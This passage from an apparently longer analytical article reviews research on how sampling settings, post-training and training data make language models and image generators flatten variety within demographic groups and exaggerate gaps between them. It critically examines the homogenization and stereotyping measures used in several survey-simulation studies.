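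Xie and Xie note that developers usually set the temperature between 0 and 1 to make the output more reliable. Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens. One common method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, then discards the rest. If three answers have probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 per cent and the threshold is 95 per cent, the third answer never appears, however many people the program simulates.

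Setting the temperature to 1 and removing the cut-offs undoes the damage done at this stage, but not any that came earlier. Wang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1 and still found flattened groups, so temperature can't have been the cause there. Raising it further didn't help much. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers were more varied than people's only on a measure that counts distinct words and word pairs.

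In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models tended to concentrate probability on a few good continuations, followed by a long tail of both good and bad ones. In an invented example, one sensible token has a probability of 90 per cent, ten sensible alternatives share 5 per cent, and 50,000 useless tokens share the last 5 per cent. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increases the alternatives' combined share to only 6 per cent, but the useless tokens' share to 69 per cent. If the question has a fixed list of answers, the analyst can exclude the useless tokens by comparing the probabilities of those answers alone.

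Image generators have a comparable setting called guidance. Many of them turn random noise into a picture in small steps. At each step the program makes one prediction using the caption and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This makes pictures fit the caption better and vary less. In an idealised version, if a caption makes one kind of picture twice as likely as another, a guidance strength of 5 makes it 32 times as likely. Xie and Xie cite research in which the prompt "Ethiopian man with his house" consistently produced scenes of poverty. That result is consistent with the effect of guidance, but the training pictures could also explain it. Lowering the guidance should restore some variety, though the pictures may match their captions less well.

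### Post-training

Post-training can make the model itself more likely to give typical answers, so that they dominate even at a temperature of 1. In one common method, people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict these judgements as a numerical reward. They then adjust the language model to increase that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

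Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the raters are part of the problem, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. The researchers then checked whether raters found an answer more helpful overall when a base model, one that had not been through post-training, considered its wording more probable. They did. In the researchers' formula,

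reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A value of zero would mean that raters had no preference for typical text.

If several answers are equally useful, the best strategy under this reward is to raise the base model's probabilities to the power of 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This has an effect like lowering the temperature, but it is built into the model. If α and β were equal, the power would be 2 and a 70/30 split would again become 84/16.

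The rating data support a preference for typical text, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The preference also does not explain all the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety in poems from one family of models at successive stages of training. The measure fell from 45 per cent in the base model to 21 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then fell by a smaller amount, to 11 per cent, after training on preferences.

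Rewards can narrow the answers even if the raters have no such bias. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that if a model perfectly maximised the usual combination of reward and penalty, the odds between two answers would be their original odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds don't change, so the rarer one stays rarer.

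Grading by correctness has a similar effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward models for guessing when they are uncertain. A grader who gave points only for matching each person's answer to the voting question would likewise favour a model that always chose "very important" over one that gave each answer as often as people do.

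Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether alignment, meaning post-training on human or AI preferences, reduces the differences among simulated people. They asked each simulated person twice which colour goes with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", because a population can look varied when each member merely answers erratically. If people have different associations, two answers from one person should be more alike than answers from two different people, as was true of human participants. In a second task, models chose which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and the researchers used a statistical method to estimate how likely the population was to hold more than one concept of each.

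The experiment compared five pairs of models, each with one aligned and one unaligned. No model matched human diversity on the colour task, and only a few unaligned models did on the other task. The aligned models were generally less diverse than their partners, although the Gemma pair was an exception in some settings. Describing each simulated person's race, gender, home town, age and job increased diversity less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia. Any variety that scrambled sentences add is unrelated to how real people differ.

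This is fairly good evidence that alignment reduces diversity, at least in small models, since all of them had 7 billion parameters. Alignment can't be the whole explanation, because most of the unaligned models fell short as well. Nearly all of those had been through supervised fine-tuning, which may have already reduced their diversity.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect of each of these stages in Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data and intermediate versions. One version, trained on worked solutions from only two other models, lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and almost none later. Another, trained on more varied examples, lost 38 per cent at that stage and a further 23 per cent during preference training. A third went straight to reinforcement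 learning, the reward-based stage, and kept 93 per cent, so training with rewards doesn't always reduce variety as drastically as the theory allows.

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, the same loss that restored variety in the survey experiment. This loss trains a model to match its examples, whether they come from thousands of survey respondents or from two other models. Some of the narrowing in Olmo 3 was desirable, because the tests included mathematics and programming, where a model that makes fewer mistakes gives less varied answers.

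One remedy that needs no retraining is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, which Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. It made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tests the method on factual questions with many correct answers and finds it similar to or slightly worse than simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87 per cent of the correct ones when it also stated probabilities and 93 per cent when it did not.

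Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews such methods, including one that trains the model on many valid answers to the same prompt and another designed to keep good but rare answers. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally likely. That suits a request for story ideas but would be wrong for a simulated survey. If all three answers to the voting question counted as good, each would get a third of the probability, and the simulated group would be more divided than the real one.

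### Text written by outsiders

A model could avoid all these losses and still misrepresent a group if its training text misrepresented that group. If outsiders wrote much of the text that names a group, a model that reproduced this text perfectly would reproduce the outsiders' picture of the group.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by asking members of a group to answer questions as themselves and asking outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They then measured which set of answers was more similar to the models' answers. For questions about what it is like to belong to the group, they made 24 comparisons for each identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. For political questions,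 the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. This pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

The result for White people may seem odd because they have written much of the English-language web. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so text that mentions it more often comes from others.

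This evidence is indirect because the study compared answers without tracing them to particular training texts, so post-training could have contributed to the resemblance. The study also shows that the models sound like outsiders, but not that text written by outsiders makes their answers less varied. It would have that effect if outsiders mostly mention a group when its best-known trait is the subject, as when blindness comes up only in discussions of sight, but the study did not test whether they do.

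If the cause is missing information about authors, names should help, because text on the web includes its author's name more often than their race. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of the group's own members, but it helped less for White men and women. Names don't reveal whether someone has impaired vision, so the more promising remedy for that group is to train on answers from people known to belong to it.

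## How much variation within groups is lost

Wang and colleagues measured flattening by asking models and people the same questions. They chose 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity they recruited 100 Americans who had it and 100 who did not, 3,200 people in all. In July and August 2023 they ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models. They told each model to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers per question for each identity.

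People and models answered in their own words. Six of the nine questions were about life in the group, politics or short messages. The other three, including a request to reply to a friend moving to a new planet, were used only to compare ways of prompting the models.

Written answers have no obvious standard deviation, so the researchers measured variety in four ways. The first is the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appear in fewer than 5 per cent of the other 99. The second and third use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The second is the average distance between pairs of answers, and the third is the sum of each number's variance across the answers. For the fourth, each answer was rated on a five-point scale, for instance from conservative to liberal, and the researchers counted how many points appeared among the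 100 answers.

The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on the five-point scale. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because an answer with even a 5 per cent probability would be missing from 100 independent attempts less than 1 per cent of the time.

People placed their own answers on the scale, but GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, so some of the difference on the fourth measure could come from the rater. The other three measures don't use the scale, and they generally agree with the fourth. One of the researchers read some of the human answers and judged that chatbots had probably written up to 8% of them. That would make people look more alike than they are and understate the gap between people and models.

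When asked about being non-binary, the models often described the same difficulty of other people ignoring one's pronouns. Some non-binary participants wrote instead about who counts as non-binary, or about using both "he" and "they", topics missing from the models' answers.

Neither raising the temperature nor replacing labels with names fully solved the problem, and the researchers tested names only as a way to reduce the resemblance to outsiders. They also found that demographic labels aren't necessary when the only goal is a wide range of ideas. GPT-4 gave more varied responses when its prompt contained invented personal details, such as having a cat named George, although on one measure part of the extra variety came from the model repeating those details.

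### Whether some groups come out more uniform than others

Psychologists have found that people tend to see less powerful groups as more uniform than dominant ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 for the same tendency, which they called homogeneity bias. They had it write texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats ranging from biographies to horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each format and group, 52,000 in all, and used embeddings to compare every pair written from the same prompt.

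Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations of the similarity score. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These effects are modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 per cent of the time. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. The racial differences appeared under all six alternative similarity measures, but the gender difference reversed under some of them for Asian and White Americans.

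The racial differences arose partly because the model wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority. That can't be the only reason, because the differences remained when the researchers looked separately at texts about hardship and texts about other things.

Lee and colleagues had no stories by human writers to compare with the model's. Their experiment therefore shows that the model's stories varied less for some groups than for others, but not how much variety any group lost. The stories were also very short and came from one model that is now old.

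In a later study of newer models and more groups, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups. Non-binary characters had the least varied self-descriptions, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters also ranked low. Male characters' self-descriptions were among the most varied. The researchers rescaled the scores separately for each model, so the comparison ranks the groups but doesn't measure how much they differ.

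Lutz and colleagues tested whether using names in prompts reduces flattening. Prompts that used a surname and title, such as "Ms. Hernandez", generally produced more varied self-descriptions than prompts that used explicit labels. So did prompts that presented the person's details as answers in an interview. The pattern did not hold for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest models in the study, whose self-descriptions were also the least varied overall. The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, did best.

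The same study shows how extreme flattening can be in a model's own probabilities. When Llama-3.3-70B answered opinion-poll questions as a member of a group, it gave one answer a probability above 0.999 in 88 per cent of cases. A thousand simulated respondents drawn from such a distribution would be expected to include at most one who disagreed. The model was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it simulated groups very poorly because it usually gave almost no probability to other answers.

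### Measuring the distance to the group's centre

These studies compare whole sets of answers, so they can't show what happens to a particular person. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 (run in March 2026), answer on behalf of real people whose own answers they knew. They took 1,000 people from the latest round of the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and used 55 questions with ordered answers, five from each of 11 topics.

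Each model answered under three conditions. With no profile, it had no information about the person and answered from its "general perspective". With a profile, it received a list of attributes including age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, it received a conversation about careers or investments instead of the list.

The study's measure of accuracy, called value alignment, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers for each person and that person's own 55 answers, averaged over all 1,000 people.

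Their main measure of lost individuality is the homogenization rate. It starts from the centre of a person's group, which is the list of the group's median answers to the 55 questions. The rate is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, centre) < distance(person's own answers, centre)

Suppose there were only two questions, the group's median answers were 3 and 3, and a woman in the group answered 1 and 4. Her distance from the centre is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. If the model answers 2 and 3 for her, those answers are only 1 from the centre, so she counts as homogenized. The researchers calculated the rate for groups defined by each of six attributes and took the average.

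They also report a variance ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group divided by that of the people's answers. The ratio is 1 if the model's answers vary as much as the people's, and below 1 if the model's answers vary less.

The table gives the results. The dialogue figures are averages over the two conversation topics.

| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Alignment, dialogue | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, dialogue | Variance ratio, profile | Variance ratio, dialogue |
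|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
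| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Giving GPT-5.1 a profile raised its alignment from 0.584 to 0.613, but the model placed 80.8 per cent of people closer to their group's centre than they really are. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate by replacing individuals with a group prototype. They call this the alignment-homogenization paradox, since the models with the highest alignment also tended to place a high share of people too close to their group's centre.

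### What a good guesser would score

The problem with this conclusion is that good guesses are usually closer to the centre than people's actual answers are. A predictor that guessed the median answers of each person's group would be exactly at the centre and score about 100 per cent. No other guesses would be better for someone who knows only the group and wants to minimise absolute error.

Better information doesn't bring the rate down quickly. The employer in the earlier example, who gave equal weight to a test score and the group mean, made the best possible use of what he knew about each applicant, but his estimate was still closer to the group mean than the applicant's true skill was about 65 per cent of the time. If he estimated 55 unrelated skills in the same way and measured the distance over all of them, his estimates would be closer to the group mean than the true skills were for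 more than 99 per cent of applicants. The rate rises because chance can push an estimate of one skill too far from the mean, but it seldom does so on average over 55 skills.

Zhong and colleagues compare the models with a human baseline of 50 per cent, which they obtained by replacing the model's answers with those of another person from the same group. This baseline has to be about 50 per cent because two people from the same group are equally likely to be the one nearer the centre. It is the score of a predictor that picks a random member of the group, rather than one that guesses well.

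The rate of 80.8 per cent therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 discarded information about individuals, because the profile contained little except which groups they belonged to. The more accurate models also had higher rates. In both the Llama and the Qwen family, the larger model had higher alignment with a profile and a higher homogenization rate, as one would expect if the larger models were simply better at guessing from a profile.

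A low rate isn't necessarily good either, because a model would score 0 whether it reproduced every person's answers perfectly or got them wildly wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile, 28.0 per cent, and also the lowest alignment.

The alignment score is itself a poor measure of differences between people. Without a profile, GPT-5.1 had no way to tell one person from another, yet it still scored 0.584. Some of the survey's questions run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, so nearly everyone gives higher numbers on the longer scales. Some opinions are also popular almost everywhere. A fixed list of answers that reflects these patterns will correlate with most people's answers. Adding the profile raised the score by 0.029.

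The variance ratio is easier to interpret, but its meaning depends on the purpose of the answers. GPT-5.1's ratio of 0.55 means that its answers varied a little over half as much as people's. That is a serious loss if the answers are meant to simulate a survey, but they may vary too much if they are meant as predictions. If the rest of a person's profile explained 10 per cent of the variation within their age group, the earlier rule for calibrated guesses would give a ratio of about 0.32. The study does not report how much the profiles explain, so we can't tell whether 0.55 is too low or too high for a predictor.

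The instructions also leave open whether the model should give its best guess about the person or an answer drawn at random from people like them. In the profile condition, the model was instructed to give "precise, personalized responses" that reflect the user's situation.

### What the two controls rule out

Zhong and colleagues checked their result in two ways. The first was a permutation test of whether the group labels matter. They shuffled the labels among the 1,000 people, so that a 70-year-old might be labelled as a member of the youngest group, and recalculated the homogenization rate. They did this 10,000 times for each model and attribute, and counted the real rate as significant if it exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled rates.

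Five models, including GPT-5.1, passed for all six attributes. Qwen2.5-7B passed for three and Llama-3.1-8B for one. For the five, the result rules out both chance and the possibility that they ignored the profile and gave everybody the same moderate answers, because those answers would be no closer to the centre of a person's real group than to the centre of a random group.

But a perfect guesser would pass the test too, because anyone who uses a profile sensibly will give answers that fit the person's own group better than a random group. The test shows that the models used group membership and adjusted their answers in the right direction, but it can't show that they adjusted too far or relied on the group when they could have relied on something else.

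GPT-5.1 could also pass the test even if only a small part of its 80.8 per cent depended on the labels. Its average z-score was 5.43, meaning that its real rate was 5.43 standard deviations above the average shuffled rate. If the shuffled rates varied about as much as a percentage from a random sample of 1,000 people, one standard deviation would be about 1.3 points. The labels would then account for about 7 points, and the shuffled rate would still be around 74 per cent.

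The other check is the condition with no profile, for which the study reports a homogenization rate of roughly 50 per cent, without figures for each model. This suggests that the models' answers aren't close to the centre by default, and that adding the profile moved most models' answers towards it. But it doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a reasonable estimate, since both would move the answers towards the group.

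Zhong and colleagues regard Qwen2.5-7B's results as critical evidence that the models' homogenization did not come only from optimizing for accuracy. Giving this model a profile lowered its alignment from 0.599 to 0.550, but its homogenization rate was still 69.4 per cent. This shows that answers can move closer to a group's centre without becoming more accurate by the study's measure. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a small model could also produce this result by optimizing for accuracy and predicting badly from the profile.

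The study does not compare GPT-5.1 with a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers and given the same profiles, which would be more informative. If GPT-5.1's answers were both closer to the centre and less accurate than that model's, GPT-5.1 would have understated the differences between people more than the evidence justified.

### Profiles and conversations

When a conversation replaced the profile, the homogenization rate fell for all seven models. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of labels triggers a group prototype, while a conversation spreads the same facts among details about the individual.

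To test the effect of length, they cut the career conversations short for 200 people. GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1 per cent after one turn and 80.5 per cent after three, but 23.6 per cent after all five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more steadily, from 61.6 per cent after one turn to 36.6 per cent after five. Qwen2.5-72B's rate barely changed and was still 72.9 per cent after five. The first turn already contained most of the demographic words, so something else in the conversation probably caused the later fall.

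GPT-5 played the user on the basis of the demographic profile, and a smaller model gave the advice. GPT-5 therefore largely invented the details that the profile didn't supply. If the simulated user sounded cautious or ambitious, for example, the real respondent might be neither. Such details can move a model's answers away from the group's centre, but can bring those answers closer to the real person only by luck.

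The alignment scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.557 with a conversation, lower than with a profile or with no information. Three other models also scored lower with a conversation than with no information. GPT-5.1's variance ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.69, so its answers regained some variety, but like random draws from a group, they were no more accurate.

The other six models did not even regain variety under dialogue, as their variance ratios fell. Their homogenization rates also fell, which can happen if a group's answers stay close together but move away from the centre as a block. However, the study also found that the average distance from the centre was smaller under dialogue than with a profile for five of the seven models. This is hard to reconcile with the lower homogenization rates, and it makes them weak evidence that conversations preserve individuality.

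The dialogue and profile conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the information provided. Only the dialogue prompt included an instruction to adopt the user's perspective, which could explain some of the difference in results.

The researchers repeated part of the test with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, which removes the problem of invented users. For three of four models, answers based on the conversations were significantly further from the group's centre than answers based on profiles. But the test measured only the distance from the centre, so it doesn't show whether the answers were any closer to what those 80 people think.

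In a small final experiment, GPT-5.1 received a profile and statements drawn from the person's real survey answers, such as that they strongly value family. Its homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements served as further clues to the person's group. The rate was highest when the model had the most information about the individual, which is another reason not to treat it as a direct measure of lost individuality.

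### Images

Flattening is easier to see in pictures. In 2023 the news site Rest of World published Victoria Turk's investigation of the image generator Midjourney. The journalists used prompts like "an Indian person" or "a house in Mexico" and generated 100 images for each combination of prompt and country, 3,000 in total. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults*, the Indian person was almost always an old man with a beard, and the Mexican person was usually a man in a sombrero. Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023) quotes the finding that "American person" mostly produced light-skinned white women in front of a flag.

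A sample of Indians made up of 100 old men is obviously unrepresentative, but smaller differences have to be measured. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 1,000 faces for each of six racial groups with Stable Diffusion XL and measured how similar the embeddings were within each group. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and White faces the least. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on varied photographs of real people, the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, so the technique did not make the original uniformity inevitable.

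They also tested the effect on viewers. People who saw six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men, all bearded, gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no pictures. Those who saw six men with varied facial hair gave lower estimates. Whether the captions credited AI or an artist made no significant difference. The participants answered right after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

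Newer generators still differ in how much variety they give each group. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Each of their 150 prompts gave an occupation, a place or a surname, without mentioning race, and asked for a plain portrait in the style of an identity photo. They generated 100 images per prompt with each model and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the faces by apparent race.

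Members of a racial group share some physical features, so their pictures should be somewhat more alike than pictures of people from different groups. The researchers therefore calculated a homogeneity gap, the average similarity within a group minus the average similarity between groups. They report that images of people classified as Black were more alike than those of other groups in all three models. Their gap for faces in Flux Schnell was 0.110. The other groups had no consistent order. In Stable Diffusion, White faces had a larger gap than Asian faces (0.107 against 0.065), although White faces had been the most varied in the older version.

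Some of these comparisons rest on few images. The classifier labelled only 172 of Imagen 4 Fast's pictures as showing Black people, and the finding that this model's darkest-skinned faces were especially alike depends on 40 pictures. Sorting by appearance could also exaggerate the uniformity, because the classifier is more likely to recognise a face as Black if it looks typical. The comparisons also lack a matching set of real portraits, so they can show that one group's images vary less than another's, but not how much less either group's images vary than the people they depict.

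## Exaggerated differences between groups

A model that gives everyone their group's mean answer loses the variation within groups but reproduces the gaps between them exactly. In practice, language models often widen the gaps as well. Over-determination means treating group membership as more predictive of people's answers than it is. It is hard to prove because accurate guesses can look over-determined too.

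### Language models against a lookup table

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng compared simulated answers with two large surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects ranging from happiness to gun permits. Another 16, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and the importance of God, came from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question they drew about 100 real respondents and gave their demographic profiles to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

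The researchers prompted each model in two ways. With the single-answer prompt, they asked it to predict how "this specific person" would answer. With the distribution prompt, they asked for the probability that the person would choose each option, and counted the most likely option as the model's guess.

For comparison, they built a lookup table from half of the survey respondents and tested it on the other half. For an American, the table gives the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses only degree and race.

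The table predicted 58.9 per cent of the American answers correctly. Sonnet matched this figure with the distribution prompt, and no model clearly beat it. Llama-3.1-8B got 49.6 per cent right with the single-answer prompt. On world values, the models were all 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The table had a large advantage because it contained thousands of real answers to the question it was used to predict, which are available only after someone has run the survey. A language model that matches the table without seeing those answers has done rather well, so the American result is not as bad as it sounds. However, a conventional statistical model trained on the same data reached 62.2 per cent, so the profiles contained some information that the language models didn't use.

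The world values result is a clearer failure, although counting only exact matches exaggerates it. Many of those questions have ten possible answers, and a guess of 7 counts as wrong if the person said 8. Sonnet's single answers were off by 1.84 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

### The stereotyping index

To measure over-determination, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated η², the share of variance explained by group membership, once for the models' answers and once for people's. Their stereotyping index is the difference:

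stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² in people

A positive index means that someone's group predicts the model's answer better than it predicts their own. The most striking case is confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' answers but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, the figures were about 10 per cent for people and 60 to 69 per cent for the models.

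These are extreme cases. The median index was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the American survey and between 0.03 and 0.14 on the world values survey, excluding one model whose answers were mostly unusable. The index uses only three of the ten American questions because η² requires answers that have a meaningful order.

The researchers conclude that the simulated population is a caricature. But a predictor that exaggerates nothing can also get a high index. Suppose political views explain 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers about banks, and everything in the profile together explains 3 per cent. A perfect guesser gives each person the true mean answer of everyone with the same profile. Within each political group these guesses average out to the group's true mean, so the variance between political groups is still 1.5 per cent of the variance in people's answers. The guesses as a whole,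 however, have only 3 per cent of that variance. Politics therefore explains half of the variation in the guesses, and the index is 0.485. In general,

η² in perfect guesses = η² in people ÷ share of variance explained by the whole profile

By this formula, a perfect guesser would reach the 67 per cent for banks if the profile explained about 2.2 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and 60 to 69 per cent on the question about men and women if it explained between 14 and 17 per cent. Both assumptions are plausible. The models could not have given these exact means, because the single-answer prompt did not allow fractional answers. But choosing one typical answer for each profile also removes individual variation, and can raise η² further.

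The researchers also used Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't require ordered answers, so they could include all the questions. But it has the same weakness. If every conservative gets one answer and every liberal gets another, V is at its maximum, even if both answers are sensible guesses.

The distribution prompt could avoid the problem, depending on how one calculates η² from a list of probabilities. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another say yes, and a model reports exactly these probabilities for every member. If the calculation treats the probabilities as shares of people giving each answer, η² is 0.01, as it is among real people. If it first reduces each person's probabilities to an average answer, η² is 1, because the averages differ between the groups but not within them. The study describes the calculation as the same for people and models but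 gives no formula for this step. It does say that the index captures the full spread within each group, which suggests the first method. If so, the positive medians with the distribution prompt, such as Sonnet's 0.10 on both surveys, would be better evidence of over-determination than the bank example.

Small samples also raise the index, because they show some differences between groups by chance even when answers are unrelated to group membership. In that case, η² averages (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) for *k* groups and *n* people. With seven political categories and 100 people, that is about 6 per cent. The human η² came from thousands of people per question, where the average would be below 0.1 per cent. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the smaller indices, but not an index of 67 per cent.

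### Wider gaps and the wrong segments

A gap between group averages is better evidence, because predicting each group's mean leaves the gap unchanged. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagined a company or public body that wants to know which group holds an attitude most strongly. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap by subtracting the lowest share from the highest.

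With the single-answer prompt, Sonnet's median gap between groups was 2.3 times the gap between real people on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world values survey. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 per cent of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the world values comparisons. In 28 per cent of the world values comparisons, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by no more than 10. This figure reached 41 per cent for two of the other models. On a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure that people are provided for, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

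A model can exaggerate differences between groups by giving each person their group's most common answer. Suppose the most common answer on a scale from 1 to 10 is 5 at one education level and 6 at another. The model would put nobody from the first group in the upper half of the scale and everybody from the second. The results show that someone who acts on single answers can be badly misled. They don't show that the model has learned something false about the groups, because it was prompted for one prediction per person.

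Small samples are a problem here too. Suppose half of all people are at the high end of a scale, regardless of their politics, and a survey includes 14 people from each of seven political categories. The share of people at the high end will differ by about 36 percentage points, on average, between the highest and lowest categories, just by chance. A survey of 100 real people could show a division that doesn't exist. Chance also affects the rate of wrongly chosen groups, and a wrong choice matters little if the groups barely differ. Comparing the models with equally small samples of real people would have shown how much of each error came from the models.

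### Drawing answers from the model's own probabilities

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used a design that avoids most of these objections. They gave models the profiles of real Americans, including their party and ideology. For two open models, they read the probability of each answer directly and used those probabilities to draw one answer at random for each simulated person. If the probabilities were right, the simulated answers would vary as people's do. They also compared two separate samples of people and found that the gaps between Democrats and Republicans differed by less than 10 per cent from one sample to the other.

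One of their three surveys was the 2024 General Social Survey. The other two came from experiments on newspaper opinion pieces and news framing, and the researchers used answers from participants who had seen neither. The table gives each result as a multiple of the human figure, so a perfect simulation would score about 1 throughout.

| Model | Survey | Gap between parties | Variance explained by party | Standard deviation within parties |
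|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Opinion pieces | 1.84 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General Social Survey | 1.39 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | News framing | 1.55 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Opinion pieces | 1.76 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | General Social Survey | 1.56 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | News framing | 1.76 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Opinion pieces | 2.23 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

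The open models assigned probabilities that put Democrats and Republicans too far apart, which is good evidence of real over-determination, at least for American politics. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme scores, but they are harder to interpret because it may have been choosing typical answers. Its interface didn't show probabilities, and it answered all of a person's questions at once.

The table also shows two reasons why party can explain too much of the variation in a model's answers. In Gemma's answers, the parties were too far apart and the members of each party were too alike. On the survey about opinion pieces, Qwen's answers varied nearly as much within each party as real ones, so almost all of its error came from the gap between party averages. The sharpening of probabilities that post-training can cause is a poor explanation for Qwen's result, because those questions had seven-point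 scales, and sharpening a bell-shaped spread of answers narrows it without moving its average. Something else seems to have moved the party averages apart.

The simulated people were also too consistent in their politics. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. Adding randomness weakens these correlations but makes answers too changeable. With the usual remedies, such as a higher temperature or an invented life story, 15 to 18 per cent of Qwen's answers switched sides between two rounds of the same questions, compared with 8 per cent of real people's answers over ten days.

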